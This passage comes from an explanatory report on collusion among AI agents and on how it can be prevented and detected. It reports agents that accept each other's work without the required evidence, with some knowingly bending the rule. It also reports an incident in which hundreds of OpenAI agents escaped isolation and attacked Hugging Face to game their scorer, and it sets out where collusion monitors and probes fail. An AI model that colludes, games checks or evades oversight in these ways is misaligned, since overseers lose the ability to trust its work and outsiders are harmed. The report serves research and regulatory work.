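Cahyono also replaced one agent in each pair with a fresh copy that had no memory of earlier episodes. In Tirole's account, breaking up a long relationship weakens the coalition. With the reward stopped, the new agent always rejected, so the two never both accepted. But the remaining agent still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini.

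If the reward continued, the newcomer soon learned to accept too. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted at least twice in half of the GPT-6-Luna runs and 13 of the 15 Gemini runs. When both agents were new, this happened in only 2 of 15 GPT-6-Luna runs and 4 of 15 Gemini runs. With DeepSeek, it happened with every pair, whether or not one agent was already in the habit of accepting. When the newcomer came from a different model, a relapse still occurred in 69 of 90 runs.

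A memory wipe is also only a temporary fix while the reward continues. Cahyono wiped both agents' memories but left the reward in place. Over the next five episodes, both agents accepted in 12% of episodes with GPT-6-Luna, 16% with Gemini and 79% with DeepSeek.

These figures may overstate how long the habit lasts, because Cahyono included only pairs that had formed it within ten episodes. How long it lasts may also depend on the task. In a small test with database questions, five GPT-6-Luna pairs almost entirely stopped accepting once they learned that the reward had ended, and both agents accepted in only 1 of 25 episodes.

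### Collusion, or two agents bending an impossible rule?

All three studies call this behaviour collusion, but much of the evidence fits two agents that each relax the rule on their own. Luo and colleagues paired ordinary Qwen agents with copies trained to follow the rule. The ordinary agents accepted without the log in 69% of their verdicts, compared with 72.5% when paired with each other, even though the trained copies almost never did the same for them. By contrast, a seller in a cartel held together by the threat of punishment would stop keeping its price high if its partner kept undercutting it.

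The agents also did little to protect each other. In an exploratory test with GPT-6-Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask each agent whether the complete log had arrived, and warn it that its partner would lose 10 points if it answered "no". Agents that had been accepting without the log told the truth all 60 times. In another test, the partner admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked the agent to accept it in return for an earlier acceptance. The agents accepted wrong work in only 2 of 27 such cases.

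The agents generally followed the rule when they could. Cahyono removed the limit on message length and planted faulty work. Agents from the three models, all of which had been accepting work without evidence, then accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

Other evidence makes the behaviour look less innocent. Some agents understood that they were breaking the rule. Rzeczpospolita quotes a Qwen agent that acknowledged it should reject, called the instruction a mere guideline, and accepted to maximise its gain. Some pairs made an agreement. One Gemini agent in Cahyono's study wrote, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable", which is explicit collusion in the ordinary sense if the principal loses by it. A partner's behaviour can also matter. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini agents accepted less often with a newcomer that always rejected than they had with their old partners.

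The agents may also have needed to believe that accepting was the right answer. Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion fell from 72% to zero when Shi, Zhang and Yang gave Gemini 3.7 Flash agents points for accepting work whether or not it was correct. Agents that cared only about points would have accepted more often.

In Luo and colleagues' run, ordinary Qwen agents accepted wrong work in 10.5% of their verdicts, and about 14% of the work they accepted was wrong. Since 13% of all the work was wrong, the principal learned almost nothing about quality from an acceptance. It would also have learned nothing if the agents had rejected everything, but then they wouldn't have passed off unchecked work as checked.

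*Colosseum* (2026) applies a stricter test. It checks whether some of the agents coordinated to pursue a hidden objective of their own and measures how much this harmed the original task. Pairs that converge without communicating don't meet the first condition, because neither agent needs the other's help or agreement. "Collusion" describes the pairs that negotiated, but the others are better described as two agents with the same incentive and excuse. Separating a pair might break up a real coalition, but it won't change a habit that an agent learned from its own feedback.

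In a clearer test, accepting work would hurt the agent that accepted it and benefit only its partner. Agents that kept accepting each other's work would then be trading favours, like Tirole's worker and engineer.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, a much larger group of agents worked together against both the company running them and an outsider. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack software, and it meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. They seem to have attacked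 Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers. Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Unlike the silent pairs in the checking game, these agents shared a goal, divided up the work and made sacrifices for each other, so the incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate against an outsider. It is much weaker evidence of belief manipulation. The agents planned to deceive a scorer that they thought would read their records, but METR understands that OpenAI's scorer did not read them. Some agents put heavy pressure on others to take risks for the group, but their success doesn't prove that they had worked out what those others believed. The agents were copies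 of the same or similar models and already wanted the same thing, so those applying the pressure may not have needed to change anyone's beliefs. METR also had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable, because the records were too long for its staff to read.

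## Preventing and detecting harmful agreements

Two sellers' agents can keep prices high only if each can tell what the other is doing and both earn more than they would by competing. A regulator can therefore restrict the information that agents exchange or remove the profit from colluding. It can also try to detect agreements after they form, or test agents before firms use them.

### Restricting what agents can tell each other

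Restricting information can work even when agents exchange no messages. In Bichler and colleagues' market, hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the price rise.

The main drawback of restricting information is that agents also use it for harmless cooperation. Suppose two hauliers' agents exchange routes so that one van can carry both firms' parcels to villages that neither firm could profitably serve alone. The same messages would let them divide up their customers and raise prices. A rule that blocks the messages prevents the cartel, but the villages also lose their deliveries. Hiding prices causes a similar problem, because buyers need them to find the cheapest seller.

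Restricting messages between agents can even cause them to accept faulty work. In the experiment where two agents checked each other's work, the limit on message length kept them from sending the evidence they needed. Once Cahyono lifted the limit, agents almost never accepted faulty work.

### Taking away the gain

Garra tested three remedies in the standard pricing market, using the prompt that had led to the higher prices. The first added a warning to the prompt saying that the market was monitored. The second added a simulated regulator that deducted expected damages from each seller's profit. The third added a seller that set random prices around the old competitive price of 1.47.

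The regulator kept a running total of how much each seller had overcharged. Each period, it deducted that total multiplied by a probability of detection, which rose with the market price. For example, a seller with a total of 50 and a 10% chance of detection would lose 5. The design follows a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington, in which a fixed fine has no effect on the price a cartel eventually settles on. If the fine is the same at 1.60 as at 1.90, a cartel willing to risk it may as well charge 1.90, but damages that grow with the overcharge remove that reason to charge more.

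The table shows results from seven runs per remedy. Unlike the earlier profit index, this index measures where the average price falls between the competitive price (0) and the monopoly price (1).

| Remedy | Average price | Price index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
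| Additional seller | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The sellers didn't know about the damages formula and saw only their reduced profits. In the last 50 periods the deductions averaged about 5% of profit, so a modest penalty was enough to keep prices near the competitive level. But this regulator knew the competitive price exactly, while a real one would have to estimate it from costs and demand. If the estimate were too low, the regulator would penalise sellers that were competing.

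Adding a seller had the largest effect. Part of that effect is ordinary competition, because a third seller lowers the competitive price to about 1.38. A regulator also can't easily add a firm to a market. Garra calls the results exploratory because they come from one model and few runs.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a more elaborate system of penalties in a Cournot market, where sellers choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms each made two products. Firms in such a market can collude by dividing it, with each taking a different product.

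The penalties followed a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm could be in and the permitted moves between them. A firm started as active and could be warned, fined and then suspended, but each stage had a route back to good standing. After each round, one program checked the firms' output for signs of market division, and another applied the listed penalty. Fines started at 35% of a round's profit and rose to 75% and then 100%.

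The system is meant to satisfy a simple condition:

p × S ≥ extra profit from colluding

Here p is the chance that the evidence triggers a penalty, and S is the expected cost of that penalty. If collusion earns a firm an extra 100 per round and the program catches it a quarter of the time, S must be at least 400 to offset the gain.

The researchers compared markets under this system, markets with no rules, and markets where the prompt banned collusion. They ran 90 markets under each condition, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone and in mixed pairs, and graded collusion from 0 to 4.

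| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Markets with severe collusion (grade 4) | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The written ban had no reliable effect. It lowered the average grade for pairs of Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised it for pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. The governance graph lowered the grade in all six pairings, though the agents didn't obey immediately. The system issued 427 fines, almost five per market.

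These results may overstate how much buyers gained. The grade measures how concentrated each product's sales are and how much each firm specialises, and the program penalises firms for the same two things. Agents could have learned to avoid both without competing much harder. Total profit fell by only 16%, and fines may account for part of that fall.

Fixed thresholds also give firms a reason to stop just short of them. One condition for relief from a fine is a concentration index of 0.65 or less. The index is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, so two firms meet this condition when one sells 77% of a product and the other 23%. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested markets with more than two firms or with direct communication, and that firms might exploit such thresholds.

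### Mediators

A mediator is a third party that helps agents reach a better outcome, for instance by acting on their behalf. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator could offer to choose the players' moves for them. If both accept, it cooperates for both, and each earns 3. If only one accepts, it defects for that player, and the one who refused earns at most 1. So neither player has a reason to refuse.

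Madmon and Tennenholtz, in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose that mediators intervene earlier, when firms choose which agents to deploy. In one of their examples, two firms each choose a model to negotiate a contract, and the second can also give its agent a tool for looking up market prices. Each firm's best choice is a cheap model, and the second firm adds the tool, so each earns 3.90. If the platform bans the tool, the first firm earns 4.62 and the second earns 3.85, which raises the total from 7.80 to 8.47 but leaves the second firm slightly worse off.

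They also used recorded payoffs from bargaining between 13 older language models to calculate the effect of mediation. A platform that limited both sides to certain Gemini models would raise the total payoff by 11%, but permitting one more Gemini model would create a second equilibrium that is worse than having no restriction. Recommending a pair of models and giving vouchers to firms that follow the recommendation would raise the total payoff by 30%.

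The mediator in these examples tries to maximise its users' total payoff, which can harm everyone else. For the two sellers in the earlier cartel example, that total is 0 at the competitive price of 2 and 25 at the cartel price of 7, so a mediator serving only the sellers would organise the cartel. If it also counted the buyers' payoffs, the total would be 50 at a price of 2 and 37.5 at 7, and it would choose 2.

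Madmon and Tennenholtz suggest treating affected outsiders as players in the model. Someone would still have to identify the outsiders, estimate their losses and require the mediator to count them. A mediator paid by sellers has little reason to count those losses voluntarily.

### Detecting collusion from outcomes

Investigators can compare market prices with an estimate of the competitive price, or check whether a price cut sets off a short price war. These checks don't require access to the agents, and they measure the harm directly. But prices can also be high because agents stopped experimenting too soon, and market data may not show which agent is responsible.

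Monitoring outcomes also detects collusion late. In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) simulated committees of three to eight agents that discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted. In some committees, one or more agents had secret instructions to push for the option that the evidence didn't support. A rule that flagged any committee with a vote for that option identified successful collusion almost perfectly after the vote, but couldn't detect any before it.

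The rule did worse on a second task, in which agents reviewed flawed code, because honest reviewers sometimes approve bad code too. When set to flag at most 1% of honest groups, the rule caught only 15% of colluding ones.

### Detecting collusion from stated reasoning

Language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so an investigator could read it for signs of collusion. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined how well nine models' stated reasoning matched their behaviour in the standard pricing market.

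They listed the causes each model mentioned, such as the rival's price affecting its own, and compared them with the statistical patterns in the market's record. They also classified each round's reasoning as cooperative, competitive or neutral and compared it with the seller's pricing, counting a price above the rival's last one as cooperative and a price below it as competitive.

With two sellers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded the most, with a profit index of 0.98. It scored only 0.68 out of 1 for describing the causes correctly, but when it said it was cooperating, it usually set cooperative prices. GPT-5 scored highest for describing causes, at 0.94, and still had a profit index of 0.56. Across the nine models, the score for describing causes was not significantly related to collusion. All three commercial models still earned more than the competitive profit when the researchers added a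 third seller.

An accurate explanation therefore doesn't show that an agent is competing. Lee and Park go further and conclude that monitoring stated reasoning can't serve as a safeguard by itself. Their results for Claude are partly evidence against this, because they note that a regulator could have identified its coordination from the reasoning alone. They didn't test how often a monitor reading the reasoning would catch collusion or raise a false alarm.

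Their measures are also crude. A seller that exactly matches its rival's high price counts as neutral, although matching can help keep prices high. When prices hardly move, the first measure can detect few patterns, which could lower the score of a seller that has settled on a high price. Stated reasoning can also cause false alarms. In the earlier test of mixed markets, Gemini agents described a price as a cooperative equilibrium when it earned them less than competition would have.

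### Detecting collusion from internal activations

In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect collusion from activations, the numbers a network computes while it produces an answer. They tested the probes on a benchmark called NARCBench. They gave every agent in a group a suspicion score and combined the scores in several ways, for example by taking the highest.

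They trained the probes on committee discussions and tested them on a card game in which agents coordinated covertly. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen colluding case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best way of combining scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding groups even after seeing examples.

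No single way of combining the scores was best across all models and tasks, so someone using the method on a new system wouldn't know which to choose. The probes also worked less well on collusion that agents developed without instructions. In one such test, agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 colluding episodes, so a monitor that read the transcripts would have found little evidence of it.

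A larger problem, according to Mohsin and Rahman, is that a probe could succeed in the original tests by detecting the instruction to collude, which every colluding agent had received and no honest agent had. They added agents that received the instruction and refused it. A probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method couldn't tell these agents from colluders, with an AUROC of 0.46. A version of another published detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. It also flagged 76% of agents coordinating for an honest purpose, so blocking every group it flagged would stop much harmless cooperation.

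The table shows how many collusion attempts each monitor caught before the committee voted, when each monitor was allowed to flag 1% of non-colluding committees.

| Monitor | Attempts caught |
|---|---|
| Rule that checks the votes | 0% |
| Program that tracks which option each agent argues for in public | 5% |
| Language model that reads the public discussion (better of two) | 25% |
| Probe trained by Rose and colleagues' method | 6% |
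| Probe trained with refusers and honest coordinators as innocent examples | 86% |
| Probe trained only on agents that received the same instruction and chose whether to collude | 19% |
| The same kind of probe, with innocent groups added to its training examples | 45% |

The 86% overstates how well this probe detects collusion. When the researchers removed the instruction from the text the model was reading, the probe's AUROC for telling colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61. The probe trained only on agents' choices still had an AUROC of 0.73 without the instruction, because all the agents in its training data had received the same instruction and differed only in what they decided. But it caught few attempts until the researchers added innocent groups to its training examples.

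Mohsin and Rahman describe the 5% as a limit on what any reader of the public discussion could achieve, but the language model in the next row did better. They are right that public text often contains little evidence, since in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for the target option before the vote.

Even a 1% false alarm rate is too high if collusion is rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 groups are colluding. A monitor that catches 45% of them also flags 999 honest groups, so only about one alarm in 23 is real. The probe with the 45% result can run at a 0.1% false alarm rate, but it then catches only 24% of attempts.

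In another test, the researchers used training to give some agents the goal of colluding, so no instruction mentioned it. The probe from the 86% row flagged every group containing such agents, but also between 21% and 28% of comparable innocent groups. A probe trained on agents' own choices raised no false alarms but caught only 14% of the groups containing colluding agents.

Probes and text monitors can complement each other. In records from Shi, Zhang and Yang's checking experiment, the agents discussed their plans openly, so a simple program that counted words had an AUROC of 0.89, while the 86% probe did no better than guessing. Neither method is well suited to detecting agents that coordinate without instructions and without saying so. Probes also require access to every agent's internal activity. The developer of a closed model has that access, but regulators and customers usually don't.

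### What antitrust law prohibits

Antitrust law mostly depends on finding an agreement. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993), the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also covers "concerted practices", a looser form of coordination than an agreement. But in *Suiker Unie* (1975), the Court of Justice accepted that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do and are expected to do. Firms are still forbidden to make contact, directly or indirectly, to influence each other's conduct in the market.

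That judgment appears to allow a pricing agent to read a rival's public prices, predict that the rival would match a cut, and keep its own price high. A practical reason for the rule is that a court can order firms to stop talking to each other, but to stop tacit collusion it would have to order each firm to set prices as if it didn't know how its rivals would react. The rule does less harm if firms rarely manage to keep prices high without talking, but the pricing experiments suggest that agents may find this easier.

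The law is better suited to agents that make an agreement in messages, as Anthropic's simulated sellers did when they fixed minimum prices. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee under the firm's control. A firm can't avoid liability by saying that its algorithm chose the price.

Recent state laws deal mainly with software that several competitors share. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to pricing algorithms that two or more parties use and that draw on competitors' data. It prohibits using or distributing these algorithms as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing anyone into adopting the prices they recommend. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff's initial complaint doesn't have to include facts that rule out independent action. A New York law in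 force since December 2025 restricts landlords' use of software that coordinates rents between property owners.

These laws could apply to a mediator that recommends prices to rival sellers. They are poorly suited to two sellers whose separate agents watch each other's public prices, because nobody has conspired or coerced anyone and the sellers don't use a shared service.

### Certifying agents before they set prices

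Harrington proposed closing this gap in 2018 by prohibiting certain kinds of pricing algorithm, whether or not the firms had agreed. Investigators would identify these algorithms by examining the code or by feeding in data and observing the resulting prices. A regulator could run the same kind of test before a firm deployed its agent.

Testing agents in advance could spare buyers from overpaying for years while a court decides what happened. Agents are also easier to test than managers, because a regulator can put an agent in a simulated market, force its rival to cut the price, and repeat the experiment as often as needed. If many firms use the same agent, one test could protect buyers in many markets.

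But the regulator would have to certify more than the model. In Garra's market with no remedy applied, changing the prompt moved the same model's price index from 0.57 to −0.17. Prices in Bichler and colleagues' market depended just as much on what the agents could see and how they answered. A firm can change any of these in an afternoon. An agent's prices also depend on its rivals. And an agent might recognise the test and compete only while it lasts.

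The usual objection is that firms already have every reason to test their agents themselves, because they are liable for what the agents do. This objection works well for explicit collusion but much less well for tacit collusion, which is lawful. Liability would give firms a reason to test for tacit collusion only if the law first prohibited it.

Cost is a stronger objection. A large retailer could easily pay for certification, but a small one might stay out of the market, and in Garra's experiment adding a seller lowered prices more than any other remedy. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring certification only from sellers with a large market share, whose high prices do the most harm.
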